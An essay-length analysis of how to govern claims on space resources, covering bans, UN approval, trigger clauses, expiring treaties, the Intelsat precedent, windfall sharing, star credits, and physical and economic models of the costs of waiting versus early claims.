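### Bans and approvals

In his 2025 essay for Forethought, MacAskill lists restrictions that governments could adopt. They could ban people from owning or using certain types or quantities of space resources, require multilateral approval before anyone claims or uses them, or rely on non-binding agreements and norms. The restrictions could cover the number of objects in orbit, resources elsewhere in the solar system, or everything beyond it. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with Fin Moorhouse and published five months earlier, gives nearly the same list, but with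 United Nations approval instead of multilateral approval.

Russia is their example of what such rules are meant to prevent. It increased its territory about 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because it had better military technology. They argue that the modern Russian state is still powerful largely because of the land it inherited.

A ban on use would stop a company from doing the same in space while the ban lasted. It would also limit how far the company could grow, since nearly all the sun's energy misses Earth. But that limit is high. MacAskill and Moorhouse put human energy production at about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth, which leaves room for roughly 10,000-fold growth before anyone has to leave the planet. They also point out that a leader could build huge solar farms on the high seas, which nobody owns either. A company that used a 20-year ban well could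 have most of the world's industry by the time the ban ended, and be ready to launch that day.

So a ban on its own postpones the advantage, and may even increase it. If the rule afterwards is still what MacAskill calls "seizers keepers", the leader just takes the same resources later. The ban removes the advantage only if people use the time to agree on another rule, or if those with complex values catch up before it ends.

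Requiring approval for each claim does more to keep claims open, because there is no date on which everything becomes available. A lead in rockets doesn't help a company unless it can also win votes. How well this works depends on whose votes count, which neither essay specifies. UN approval could mean a majority in the General Assembly, where Luxembourg has the same vote as China. It could also mean a resolution of the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a rival's claim. The five would then jointly control the solar system's resources, and would presumably trade approvals.

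### Triggers

MacAskill also suggests restrictions that would take effect only once some condition was met, such as the space economy growing to 1% of the size of Earth's, or the start of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up AI research and so produce better systems that speed it up further. Such conditions should make a treaty easier to sign, because governments that consider rapid expansion into space a fantasy would expect to give up nothing.

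The 1% threshold may be closer than it sounds. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* puts the private space industry at just over $300 billion a year and cites a Morgan Stanley forecast of more than $1 trillion by 2040. The world economy produces a little over $100 trillion a year, so the industry is about a third of the way to the threshold, mostly from selling satellite services to people on Earth. Satellite broadband could therefore trigger a treaty that governments wrote with asteroid mining in mind.

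The opposite error, reaching the threshold too late, would be worse. Suppose a company's machines mined asteroids only to build more machines. The company would sell nothing, so statisticians might record very little output until the machines were everywhere. The size of the space economy is itself an easily specified stand-in for how close anyone is to taking over the solar system's resources, which is harder to define. A company with a reason to stay below the threshold could probably find a way.

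Governments would also have little time to react. MacAskill considers the possibility of an economy that doubles every six months. At that rate, a space economy would grow from 1% of the size of Earth's economy to the same size in a little over three years if Earth's economy did not grow. Governments would need to have finished negotiating long before the trigger. They would also need to have agreed on what happens to resources that people took before it, because letting those claims stand would protect whoever was already ahead.

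An intelligence explosion would be hard to see from outside. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing on a clear marker for its start, such as AI systems automating half the work of machine-learning researchers. The company that crossed this line would know first, and it would have a strong reason to hide the fact if crossing the line put its space plans on hold.

### A clause about leaving the solar system

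MacAskill's most modest suggestion is to add a clause to any new law or treaty on space. The clause could make travel beyond the solar system, and ownership of anything there, conditional on international agreement, or it could permit such travel only after verification that the purpose is scientific. MacAskill and Moorhouse also propose that nobody send probes to settle other star systems, at least temporarily or unless there is widespread approval. This would give people time to use superintelligent AI to help decide how to govern settlement.

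Small differences in a treaty's wording could matter a great deal later. MacAskill notes that the Outer Space Treaty refers repeatedly to "the Moon and other celestial bodies", as if the rest of the solar system were an afterthought, although those other bodies contain vastly more resources than the Moon. He and Moorhouse expected governments to make major new agreements on space by around 2027. The last significant agreement had gone almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. MacAskill thinks a clause about other stars might meet little resistance.

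80,000 Hours gives a reason to think he is right. Any one country is less likely than humanity to survive until a given date, so governments should care less about very distant gains than humanity should. This makes it easier for them to be generous about other star systems, and they may use their votes on such matters to show that they are cooperative. The organisation adds that it isn't obvious that this happens in practice.

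But governments would find the clause easy to accept partly because it restricts nothing that anyone wants to do soon. It leaves the solar system open to claims, so a company could legally capture much of the sun's output and then ignore the clause's limits on other stars.

The exception for science is also hard to police. A probe that carries instruments might also carry machinery for copying itself, and its owner could send it new instructions after launch. 80,000 Hours lists the rules for such instructions among the questions to settle in advance. The clause could cancel an early lead in claiming other stars, which hold by far the most resources, but only if something else prevents anyone from becoming dominant within the solar system.

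### Agreements that expire

Governments that refuse to wait might still agree to make their rules provisional. MacAskill would like every major new law or institution to include a reauthorisation clause, under which it lapses after a stated period unless legislators renew it. He thinks this makes most sense for decisions that nobody yet has the wisdom to make well, such as how to use space resources.

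The idea is much older than space travel. *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of September 1789, argues that the earth belongs "in usufruct" to the living, so each generation may use it and enjoy what it yields but may not bind the next. Jefferson calculated the longest a law could remain valid from a table of deaths compiled by the French naturalist Buffon. Half of the people aged 21 or over at any moment would be dead within 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this up to 19 years, after which most of the adults who could have consented to a law would be dead.

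Jefferson argued that a law that lapses by itself is much easier to deal with than one that somebody has to repeal. He anticipated the objection that later generations can always repeal a law they dislike, and answered that the power of repeal would be equivalent to automatic expiry only if the majority could always get its way. In practice, factions capture legislatures, bribery corrupts them, and representation is unequal.

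In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, his reply of February 1790, Madison found the idea impressive but impractical. He argued that most property rights depend on laws, so if the laws lapsed, people who wanted to restore the old distribution of property would fight those who wanted a new one. Property would lose value as the expiry date approached, and the uncertainty would favour shrewder and more enterprising people. Madison also argued that the living have a free claim only to the earth in its natural state, and that they take on obligations if they benefit from improvements the dead have made.

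Expiry dates on licences help keep claims open, but expiry dates on bans favour whoever is waiting for the ban to end. Suppose a treaty bans asteroid mining for 20 years. When the ban lapses, mining becomes legal, so a company that wants to mine only has to block renewal. If the treaty instead licenses mining for 20 years, the asteroids become common property again when the licences lapse, and the company needs other people's consent to continue. Jefferson's argument supports this kind of expiring licence. Even so, the company would keep its profits and experience, and it could use Madison's point about improvements to argue for compensation for whatever it had built.

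The right length for the term is also unclear. MacAskill mentions 20 years, but he and Moorhouse expect advanced AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. At ten times the normal pace, a law would have to lapse in under two years to span as much change as Jefferson's 19-year term would at the normal pace. MacAskill therefore suggests that a law could run in "subjective" time and end after computers had done a certain amount of work. The term would then adjust to the pace of events, but whoever owned most of the computers could make a ban end early by running them harder.

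### Intelsat as a test of interim terms

MacAskill's example of a successful temporary agreement is Intelsat, which governments founded in 1964 to own and run a global network of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States had the technology and money to build the network alone. It wanted partners because a shared system would be a better propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, and because the network needed other countries to build or accept ground stations on their territory.

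The interim terms favoured the United States, which began with 60.1% of the votes and could never fall below 50.5%, though major decisions also needed 12.5% from other members. In exchange, it promised to negotiate permanent terms later, by which time everyone expected its technological lead to have shrunk.

The interim Intelsat treaty, *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (FCDO, 1966), set deadlines but no expiry date. Intelsat's governing committee had to recommend permanent arrangements by January 1969, and members aimed to bring them into force by January 1970. The interim terms would continue until the permanent ones took effect. This avoided the legal gap that Madison feared, but it gave the United States a reason to stall, and American negotiators wanted the interim period to last as long as possible. The permanent terms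 took effect in February 1973, three years late. They capped the American vote at 40% and transferred management of the network from an American company, COMSAT, to Intelsat.

So the leader, the United States, gave up formal power on terms it had accepted nine years earlier, which is encouraging, but by then it had already made the decisions it cared about most. During the interim period it secured a network of geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator, rather than the likely alternative, a system of lower-orbit satellites run by the telephone company AT&T. The treaty also required any permanent arrangement to protect the investments that members had already made. A similar promise about space resources would let a leader keep whatever it built first.

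The bigger difference is that American dominance in satellites was expected to fade. Forethought's study of Intelsat acknowledges that the United States might refuse the same trade over AI if it expected its dominance to grow. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) raises the same problem for any fixed-term agreement between great powers. The stronger side at renegotiation will get better terms. If both sides know this, they may race to be stronger by that date, and the agreement could collapse before it expires. Interim terms work best when a lead is shrinking, because a leader whose advantage is compounding, as it might in space, only has to delay using it and can demand more when the terms expire.

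Other proposals would set interim terms for the organisation that builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most capable humans at nearly all economically useful thinking. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* draws heavily on Intelsat and tries to avoid locking in major decisions. Because the first AGI project might grow into a world government, *Thoughts on AGI and world government* recommends that a coalition of democracies run it under a time-limited arrangement, with fixed votes for each country and permanent terms to follow. If the project did become a world government, it is hard to see who could enforce the expiry date.

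### Sharing the income

All of these designs need governments to hold back for a while. 80,000 Hours doubts that they will, because companies have money to make in space and states fear that their rivals will dominate it. MacAskill also thinks the world probably won't choose to delay, and that widespread settlement may happen only a few years after people realise it is coming. So both also want people to work out how to allocate resources before anyone can reach them.

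One principle for keeping claims open is the *common good principle* from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which holds that people should create superintelligent AI for the benefit of all humanity. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) made allocation one of four headings for judging policy, and expected self-replicating spacecraft to open up astronomical resources. A summary of their paper, *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, gives two arguments for sharing. The first is that everyone bears the risk of superintelligence, so everyone should get a share of the gains. The second is that many values need few resources, so a tiny guaranteed share could satisfy them.

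The summary estimates that 0.00001% of economic output might be enough to give every human an income of $40,000. That would require an economy about 30 million times the size of today's, which is hard to imagine without resources from space. Such a guarantee would meet people's private wants at very little cost, but it wouldn't do much for someone who cares what happens to the rest of the output.

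*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed a contract in which AI companies would voluntarily bind themselves to donate a meaningful part of their profits if these ever became enormous, for example more than 1% of the world's output, which today would be over $1 trillion a year. In Future of Life Institute's *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe*, interviewer Lucas Perry described this as an attempt to serve Bostrom's principle. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American company law allows directors to sign, because the promise costs shareholders little on average, given how unlikely such profits are, and may improve the company's relations with employees, customers and governments.

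The clause would spread some of the gains from an early lead, but it would not freeze anything or remove the lead. The company keeps the factories, rockets and AI systems that produced the windfall. The amount it owes also depends on its profit, so it owes less if it spends its income on research and launches. A company whose AI systems pursue territory might make hardly any profit.

### Sharing the resources

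Governments could instead share out the resources themselves. The simplest way to avoid "seizers keepers" is to auction them, as governments have done with radio frequencies. Nobody could own part of the radio spectrum in the early twentieth century, and people treated the first serious proposal to auction it as a joke. The first American auction raised over $600 million, according to Forethought's 2026 paper, and later ones raised tens of billions. But an auction favours the richest bidder, which may well be the company that would have reached the resources first.

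Equal shares look much fairer. The 2026 paper imagines the United States defending and administering a number of stars for its citizens, and giving each citizen an equal "star credit" that they could sell. This would be equal only among Americans. A global version would need a rule about who counts, and MacAskill asks whether future generations, past generations and digital people should have shares. Including digital people is risky because a being that can copy itself could claim another share for every copy. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that one vote per AI system would give most political power to whichever systems copied themselves fastest. Equal shares would similarly reward self-copying, which is about as simple as a goal can be.

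If governments solve this and issue one credit to each of the eight billion people alive, the result might resemble what happened in Russia in the 1990s. The Russian government gave every citizen an equal voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold them almost immediately for very little, and a small group of insiders ended up with much of the wealth.

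Star credits would be even harder to value than shares in a factory. If people sold them for $100 each, buying all of them would cost $800 billion, less than one year's profit for a company that had reached the Windfall Clause's threshold. The price would rise as the company bought more, but by then it might own most of them. Tradeable shares therefore delay an early leader's advantage only until it has bought out everyone else.

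Such sales wouldn't necessarily all be bad. Someone with no interest in distant stars might reasonably prefer a comfortable life now, and a ban would leave that person worse off. The case for restricting sales is strongest while few people understand what they own and their AI systems can't yet use it for anything more complex than profit.

### Limits on selling

*Inalienable* shares, which owners can't transfer, would stop the leader from buying up the endowment. Alternatively, everyone could own the resources jointly, with a public agency or some collective decision-making process managing them. Either design would neutralise a wealth advantage much better than star credits, but the leader could still seek control by other means. An owner who can't sell a star system might lease it out for a very long time, unless the law forbids that too. And if an agency decides how to use the stars,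 people will compete to influence it. Most democracies prohibit the sale of votes, but the 2026 paper notes that money still affects political outcomes.

The same paper suggests a compromise in which people could commit no more than, say, 10% of their eventual share through early deals. This cap would leave every seller with at least 90% of their share. But a company that bought the permitted 10% from everyone would own a tenth of the endowment, nearly 900 million times as much as any one seller kept. A cap on how much any one buyer can own would prevent this if regulators could recognise front companies. If either cap expired after the first few years, the buying would start again.

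The 2026 paper also suggests that both sides to a deal might agree in advance to let a future AI model void it if the model judged the deal ill-conceived given what was knowable at the time. The model would have to distinguish misjudgement from regret at losing a bet. The paper also considers limiting deals to people who can show that they understand them, though this would exclude many who wanted to take part. According to the paper, none of these safeguards would sort good deals from bad ones exactly.

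Several designs could work better together than alone. Governments might fix equal shares of the universe's resources now, ban the use of those resources until human values can be specified more fully, and cap sales of shares until the ban ends. A company with more money and better rockets could then gain very little in space during the ban. Agreeing on shares early would itself lock in a division of the resources, but people could still decide later what to do with their shares.

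The agreement would also have to guarantee every owner transport at a regulated price. Otherwise, an early advantage could return through control of transport. If one company ran nearly all the world's launches when the ban ended, a person with a claim to a distant star system would depend on that company to reach it, and the company might ask for half the system as its fee.

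## Physical estimates of the cost of waiting and the speed of a first claimant

During any moratorium on claims in space, galaxies drift out of reach. If that loss were large, even a well-designed moratorium could do more harm than good. Physics also limits how much anyone could gain by breaking the moratorium, and how soon.

### How cosmic expansion puts galaxies out of reach

Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculated the loss from waiting under the standard model of cosmology, in which constant dark energy makes space expand at an accelerating rate. Gravity holds the Milky Way together with 54 neighbouring galaxies (the Local Group), but the space between such groups keeps expanding, so a probe heading for another group has to cross a gap that grows during the journey. If its target is now more than 16.5 billion light years away, the gap grows too fast for even light leaving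 today to cross it.

This limit moves inwards by about one light year each year. When a sphere shrinks slightly, the fraction of its volume lost is about three times the fraction of its radius lost, so the yearly loss of volume is 3 divided by 16.5 billion, or one part in 5.5 billion. Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion. About 20 billion galaxies lie inside the limit, and about three pass beyond it every year.

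At this rate it takes 50 million years to lose 1% of the reachable galaxies. A delay of a billion years would lose about 20%, and after about 150 billion years nobody could leave the Local Group. Slower probes can reach fewer galaxies, but delay reduces that number by nearly the same proportion at any speed above about 2% of the speed of light. Ord had already used the one-in-five-billion figure in *The Precipice* to argue against rushing into space.

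The calculation assumes that dark energy stays constant, which means that *w*, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, is −1. When Ord wrote, measurements put *w* within about 10% of −1. A value a little above −1 would give similar results, and one above −1/3 would remove the limit on reachable galaxies. A value below −1 would make waiting much more dangerous, because expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms.

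### What a wait costs, and by whose values

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many future lives would be lost through delay. It assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies around our own, contains 10 trillion stars, and that each could support 10 billion biological humans. Each century of delay would then mean 10²³ fewer lives, or more than 10 trillion per second. If people could live as computer simulations, the figure would be about 10²⁹ per second.

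Bostrom concluded that safety matters more than haste, even though these numbers seem to call for haste, because galaxies last for billions of years and a delay of a few decades hardly changes the total. He estimated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, which implies that a year's delay loses less than a billionth of the future's value. Christiano, discussing his decoupling proposal, put the loss at about a billionth per year but showed no calculation.

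Ord measures the loss from waiting by the galaxies that become permanently unreachable, while Bostrom measures it by the years in which the light of reachable stars goes unused. The table applies their estimates and Christiano's to three possible delays.

| Wait | Reachable galaxies lost (Ord) | Share of galaxies lost (Ord) | Share of value lost (Christiano) | Biological lives forgone nearby (Bostrom) |
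|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | About 300 | 0.000002% | 0.00001% | 10²³ |
| 10,000 years | About 30,000 | 0.0002% | 0.001% | 10²⁵ |
| 1,000,000 years | About 3 million | 0.02% | 0.1% | 10²⁷ |

A million-year wait would lose 3 million galaxies and leave nearly 20 billion, which is why supporters of a long reflection call the loss small.

Whether the lost galaxies matter depends on one's moral view. They matter to total utilitarians, who want as much welfare as possible. Bostrom pointed out that they also matter to people who value friendship, noble character or beauty, if those people think that more of these is always better and that it doesn't matter when they exist. Someone who only wants a comfortable life for everybody on Earth loses practically nothing.

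Two other views make a short wait look much worse. On a *person-affecting* view, people have obligations only to those who exist or will exist, so it is no loss if a possible person never exists. But a 100-year wait would outlast nearly everyone alive today, and they could miss whatever space might have offered them. Bostrom therefore thought that a person-affecting utilitarian would have to balance safety against speed, especially if medicine might soon let people live long enough to benefit. A moratorium on claims in space need not slow medicine down, however. The other view is that later goods are worth less simply because they come later. Someone who discounts by 1% a year would regard a century's delay as a loss of 63%, regardless of how many galaxies moved out of reach in that time.

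Owners may even have reason to leave their resources unused for a very long time. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information falls with temperature, and the universe is cooling. Ord calculates that the background temperature will reach its minimum in about 1.4 trillion years, so someone who wanted to do as much computing as possible might collect matter now and wait until then to use it. He notes that other physicists have questioned this strategy, and that hardware might never work at such temperatures. If the strategy is sound, people who followed a ban would lose nothing by leaving resources unused, but they would still lose something if the ban also kept them from reaching those resources.

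These are the losses if everyone waits. Someone who waits while a rival launches could lose far more, depending on how quickly the rival can act.

### From one square kilometre of panels to billions of galaxies

Armstrong and Sandberg made the best-known estimate in *Eternity in six hours* (2013), while investigating why nobody has seen aliens. They argued that an advanced civilisation could easily settle other galaxies, and used humanity as their example. They assumed no new physics, but allowed any technology that copies something found in nature, such as self-replication or intelligence, and assumed that machines could automate any task.

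The energy comes from a *Dyson swarm*, a vast number of separate mirrors and solar collectors orbiting the sun. Armstrong and Sandberg propose building it from Mercury's material. Half of the planet's mass, spread over a sphere at Mercury's distance from the sun, would make a layer of iron half a millimetre thick, which is thicker than the mirrors need to be.

Machines begin with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. A third of the sunlight becomes useful energy, and a tenth of that energy launches material into space. It takes five years to turn this material into collectors and move them into position. The new collectors send energy back to Mercury to speed up the mining. On these figures, one square kilometre of collectors can lift enough material in five years to make nearly 700 more. Mercury is used up after 31 years, most of it in the last four. Because growth is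 exponential, machinery ten times less efficient would add only a couple of decades.

The swarm then powers the launch of self-copying probes. Armstrong and Sandberg distinguished the *replicator*, the part that must arrive and copy itself, from the probe that carries it. They chose a 30-gram replicator, reasoning that a one-gram acorn can build a large structure that makes more acorns. Electromagnetic guns would launch the probes, converting half of the energy into motion, so a probe would need fuel only to slow down. A fission rocket that could stop a 30-gram replicator from half the speed of light would still weigh about 35 tonnes.

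The table gives their four options. The launch times assume that the entire swarm is used only for launches, and the probe masses assume 30-gram replicators.

| Way of slowing down | Launch speed, relative to light | Mass of probe | Galaxies in reach | Launch time, 30-gram replicator | Launch time, 500-tonne replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
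| Fusion rocket | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter rocket | 99% | 5 kg | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| No rocket, slowed by cosmic expansion | 99% | 1 kg | 4.13 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

The six hours in the title are the slowest case for the small replicator. The last column uses a 500-tonne replicator, based on a conservative design from 1980, and shows how much the results depend on a tiny payload. In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill claims that minutes or hours of the sun's output could send probes to every star system in the Milky Way and to all other galaxies, which also requires small spacecraft. But a first claimant doesn't have to reach everything at once. A full swarm could still launch 500-tonne replicators with fusion rockets towards about 67,000 galaxies a year, while the expansion of the universe puts only about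 three a year out of reach.

Armstrong and Sandberg thought their assumptions about rockets and dust were the weakest. They assumed that a fission rocket could release 90% of the energy theoretically available from its fuel. At 50%, the same probe would weigh more than a hundred times as much. The assumption about dust matters even more. A grain weighing about a trillionth of a kilogram could destroy a probe travelling at 99% of light speed, and they calculated that 31 probes would have to set out at that speed for one to reach the most distant galaxies. This number grows exponentially with the amount of dust, so ten times as much dust would raise it to over 700 trillion. They accepted that travel beyond the Local Group would then become problematic.

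The 31 years begin once someone already has self-replicating factories. No one has built one on Earth, let alone on Mercury, so the figure is not a forecast. The calculation does show fairly well that energy and raw materials would not delay a first claimant for long.

### When later probes overtake earlier ones

A probe that leaves first may not arrive first. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, gave the condition for overtaking. If a destination is *L* light years away, and speeds are fractions of the speed of light, a probe that leaves *d* years late at speed *v*₂ still beats one travelling at *v*₁ when

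*L*/*v*₁ − *L*/*v*₂ > *d*.

Suppose one company breaks a 100-year moratorium on its first day, with probes that travel at half the speed of light, and everyone else leaves when it ends, with probes that travel at 80% of the speed of light. The others would arrive first at any destination more than about 133 light years away. The company would be first to roughly 40,000 stars, at the stellar density Sandberg uses, out of about 250 billion in the galaxy.

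Waiting is fairly safe against a rival that launches crude probes early, but much less safe if the rival's technology is already close to perfect. If the company's probes travel at 99% of the speed of light, latecomers can't overtake them within about 9,900 light years, however good their engines are. Latecomers who left 25,000 years late could still be first to the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away, but only by travelling at very nearly the speed of light, which dust and radiation may make impossible.

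The company also wouldn't sit in its bubble for 100 years. Sandberg considers two groups racing to a destination 200 light years away. One has 80% of a solar system's resources and gets there in 240 years. The other is poorer and would take 361 years to go directly, but if it first collects resources from nearby stars, it can launch much faster probes and arrive after 214 years. The richer group could do the same. In Sandberg's analysis, if both groups have mature technology and can see each other's plans, the group with more resources wins every destination because it can match each of its rival's launches with a faster one.

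This gives the weaker group a reason to launch early and in secret. It could also aim for the edge of the reachable universe, where a large enough head start becomes permanent because the expansion of the universe eventually puts the group beyond any pursuer's reach. Sandberg's conclusions hold for civilisations that can convert matter perfectly into energy, so they describe the end of a long technological race better than its beginning. But they suggest that controlling resources at home would usually matter more than leaving early.

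### Why a lead in the solar system pays off first

According to Ord's figures, the sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, some 2 billion times what reaches Earth. The Milky Way gives off 100 billion times as much as the sun, and all the reachable galaxies together give off about a billion times as much as the Milky Way. The solar system therefore has only about one part in 10²⁰ of the starlight that anyone could ever collect.

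Hardly anyone could reach the rest of the universe without the Sun's energy. Humanity uses about 12 trillion watts today. At that rate, launching a single 15-tonne fusion probe at 80% of light speed would take the whole world's power for nearly five years. Armstrong and Sandberg's completed Dyson swarm could supply that energy in 14 millionths of a second.

A small part of the swarm would be enough to dominate everyone else. Collectors that caught 0.1% of the sun's light would supply, after losses, about 10 billion times the power humanity now uses. The Effective Altruism Forum post *3 stages of competition for the long term future* estimates that a growing swarm would be about 80 times its initial size after four years, so a rival who noticed it then would have to invest $40 billion to match an initial $500 million. Earlier collectors orbiting closer to the sun could also block the light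 from later ones.

The post gives about a 70% chance that events on Earth will settle humanity's long-run direction, and assigns nearly all the rest to competition within the solar system. These figures are guesses, as is its estimate that a swarm would take 20 to 60 years to build. Commenters challenged these estimates. One calculated that machines doubling in number every month could take Mercury apart in about four years. Another thought that growth on Earth might make one actor dominant before anyone went to space.

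The post also suggests that a company could disguise the early stages as asteroid mining, though it gives this only a 20% chance of working, and not for long. A commenter compared today's space industry to a medieval blacksmith trying to build a modern battery factory. Catching up would take an effort larger than the Apollo programme, which would be hard to keep secret. This seems right for the next few years, but it is less reassuring for a world that already has thousands of mining machines in orbit, because a swarm would then look like more mining machines.

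Claims on other stars would yield resources far more slowly. A probe travelling at half the speed of light would take more than eight years to reach the nearest star system. If the system had a suitable planet, building a swarm there might take another three decades, and a message reporting success would take over four years to return. Even at the speed of light, reaching half of the accessible galaxies would take 30 billion years.

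Nothing could ever return to us from most of the reachable galaxies. Ord calculates that a round trip is possible only within about 8.2 billion light years, half the distance to the edge of the reachable universe, which leaves out seven-eighths of its volume. A government that wants power on Earth would gain nothing from owning a galaxy beyond that limit. Those galaxies would matter mainly to people who care what happens there for its own sake, and to machines with goals such as occupying as much territory as possible.

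An agreement could therefore be flexible about when anyone leaves for other galaxies, but its parties would need to act within years, or possibly months, if somebody began building a swarm.

### Whether owners could hold what they reach

The value of an early launch also depends on whether star systems are easier to defend than to attack. If they are, whoever arrives first can keep what they claim, so a moratorium has to stop every early launch. If attackers have the advantage, arriving first secures very little because the strongest power can take what it wants later. A lead in the solar system would then carry over to the stars, and there would probably be more war.

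Sandberg assumed that nobody could profitably take a claimed system. An owner who was about to lose could destroy the resources, so the invader would use up its own resources and gain nothing. This threat deters an invader who wants the resources, but not one who wants the owner to have less or simply wants to hold territory. It also requires an owner who is willing to carry it out.

*3 stages of competition for the long term future* reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. It estimates that a defender with a Dyson swarm could hold off an attacker with five times its resources, and perhaps twenty. The defender can use nearby energy and materials, and repair damage as it happens. An attacker 100 light years away has to guess what defences will exist when its weapons arrive, and then wait another century to learn whether they worked.

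Others are less sure. In one online debate, a participant put the chance that defenders have the advantage at about 80%, and guessed that unrestrained competition for the galaxy would therefore waste about 20% of its value on average. When another participant asked for the reasoning behind the 80%, the reply was mostly that space is big and hard to cross. There is also a good argument that attackers would have the advantage. The most efficient structures for collecting energy may be huge, flimsy and unable to dodge, so an owner might have to choose between using a star well and defending it. Weapons that set off a destructive chain reaction could also make defence hopeless. Nobody has modelled such a war in enough detail to justify a numerical estimate.

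A five-to-one defensive advantage would protect one star system against another of the same size, but somebody with a thousand systems could still overwhelm small owners one at a time. The first distribution would last only if it were fairly equal, or if small owners could defend each other across distances that take years to cross.

The advantage would also take time to develop. According to the Forum post, attackers would have the upper hand for about 20 years after a probe arrives, until it has built a primitive swarm. A probe that leaves today at half the speed of light reaches a star 20 light years away in 40 years. A rival that leaves 50 years later at 80% of light speed arrives 35 years after the first probe, and by then the system may be well defended. If the star is 100 light years away, the rival arrives 25 years before the first probe and has that time to prepare.

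## Economic models of when waiting helps and when it backfires

A short wait would physically put few of the universe's resources out of reach, so whether waiting is worthwhile depends mostly on what competitors do in the meantime. A simple model with two groups shows how much could change during the wait. Group E pursues easily specified goals and starts with 1% of the world's resources, while Group C pursues complex values and holds the other 99%. E grows faster because its AI systems are easier to build and train. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

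### How a group with 1% can overtake the rest

Suppose E's continuous growth rate is 0.2 a year higher than C's, so E's resources grow by about 22% a year relative to C's. If the difference in growth rates is *g*, then after *t* years E's resources have multiplied, relative to C's, by *R* = exp(*g* × *t*). If E started with a share *s*, its share is now

*sR* / (*sR* + 1 − *s*).

After ten years *R* is 7.4, and E's share has risen from 1% to about 7%. After twenty years *R* is 55, and E's share is about 36%. E overtakes C after 23 years and has 80% after 30. C could respond to E most easily during the first decade, but it may not worry much then, because its share falls only from 99% to 93%.

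A growth gap of 0.2 a year would be implausible in today's economy. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* puts growth in income per person in the leading economies at about 2% a year since 1900, so the gap would be ten times the growth rate. If E grew only 0.002 a year faster than C, it would need 2,300 years to catch up. But the same report considers whether advanced AI could push world growth above 30% a year, in which case C might grow by 10% a year and E by 35%. Catching up depends only on the gap multiplied by the time, so with a gap a hundred times larger, E catches up a hundred times sooner.

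A ban on using space might not stop this in time. If C's continuous growth rate is 0.3 and E's is 0.5, the two groups exhaust Earth's roughly 10,000-fold room for growth after about 27 years, by which time E has 69% of the total.

Such a rapid change in shares has some precedent. Tom Davidson notes in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. But Davidson describes a kind of growth that would protect C. Once AI can do most work, a larger economy can build more AI workers and robots, which may make it grow faster than a smaller one. If each group's growth rate is proportional to its size, C's economy could grow a hundredfold while E's grew by 1%.

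C gets this protection only if its members trade with each other as a single bloc. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal resources, 51 of whom stop trading with the other 49 and outgrow them. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. A shared ideology might prevent such splits, but C's members disagree about what is good. If E ever passed half of the total, its size would become an advantage. A reader commenting on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argued that even a small nation could outgrow everyone else if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, in AI improving AI, and nobody attacked or blockaded it.

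Copying would narrow E's lead. Davidson considers it the best reason to doubt that one country could outgrow the world, because countries that are behind can adopt inventions without repeating the research. C could likewise copy E's chips, robots and factories. But C can't copy the simplicity of E's goal without giving up its own goal, so copying removes the part of E's lead that comes from technology but not the part that comes from the specification gap.

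E's share can also grow without E being more productive. Christiano worried that people would hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. If members of C hand over 1% of their resources this way each year, E's share reaches about 10% after a decade, even if both groups grow at the same rate. This is more than E gained from its growth advantage in the first calculation, because C has so much to give away.

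### Four rules for dividing unclaimed resources

Now suppose there is also a stock of unclaimed resources so large that whoever gets most of it will own most of everything. Suppose E has 1% of the world's people as well as 1% of its resources. While the specification gap is open, E is also better at claiming, because it can launch a machine as soon as the machine works, while C has to check that its machines will do what people want when they arrive. Assume this lets E claim 20 times as much as C per unit of resources already held.

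The groups could divide the stock on a first-come basis, in proportion to each group's power on the day of the division, or equally per person. They could also postpone the division, but they would still need one of these rules at the end of the wait. The table gives E's share of the stock. In the columns where the gap closes, E keeps its growth advantage until the end of the wait and then loses both advantages at once.

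| Rule | Divide today | Wait 10 years, gap closes | Wait 10 years, gap stays open | Wait 20 years, gap closes | Wait 20 years, gap stays open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come | 17% | 7% | 60% | 36% | 92% |
| In proportion to power | 1% | 7% | 7% | 36% | 36% |
| Equal per person | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

If the alternative is a scramble today, a ten-year wait that closes the gap cuts E's share from 17% to 7%. A ten-year wait that leaves the gap open raises it to 60%, because E enters the scramble with more resources and is still better at claiming. Waiting therefore helps C only if C closes the gap within 15 years. Closing the gap removes E's 20-fold advantage in claiming, but E's relative power grows by 22% a year during the wait, and after 15 years that growth cancels out the lost advantage.

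Waiting also helps if it gives people time to replace a first-come, first-served rule with equal shares, even if the gap never closes. E's share of the stock then falls from 17% to 1%, whatever E has accumulated elsewhere. This assumes that owners don't sell their shares to E and that E accepts the equal-shares rule. The second assumption is doubtful because E may be a group with 36% of the world's power by then.

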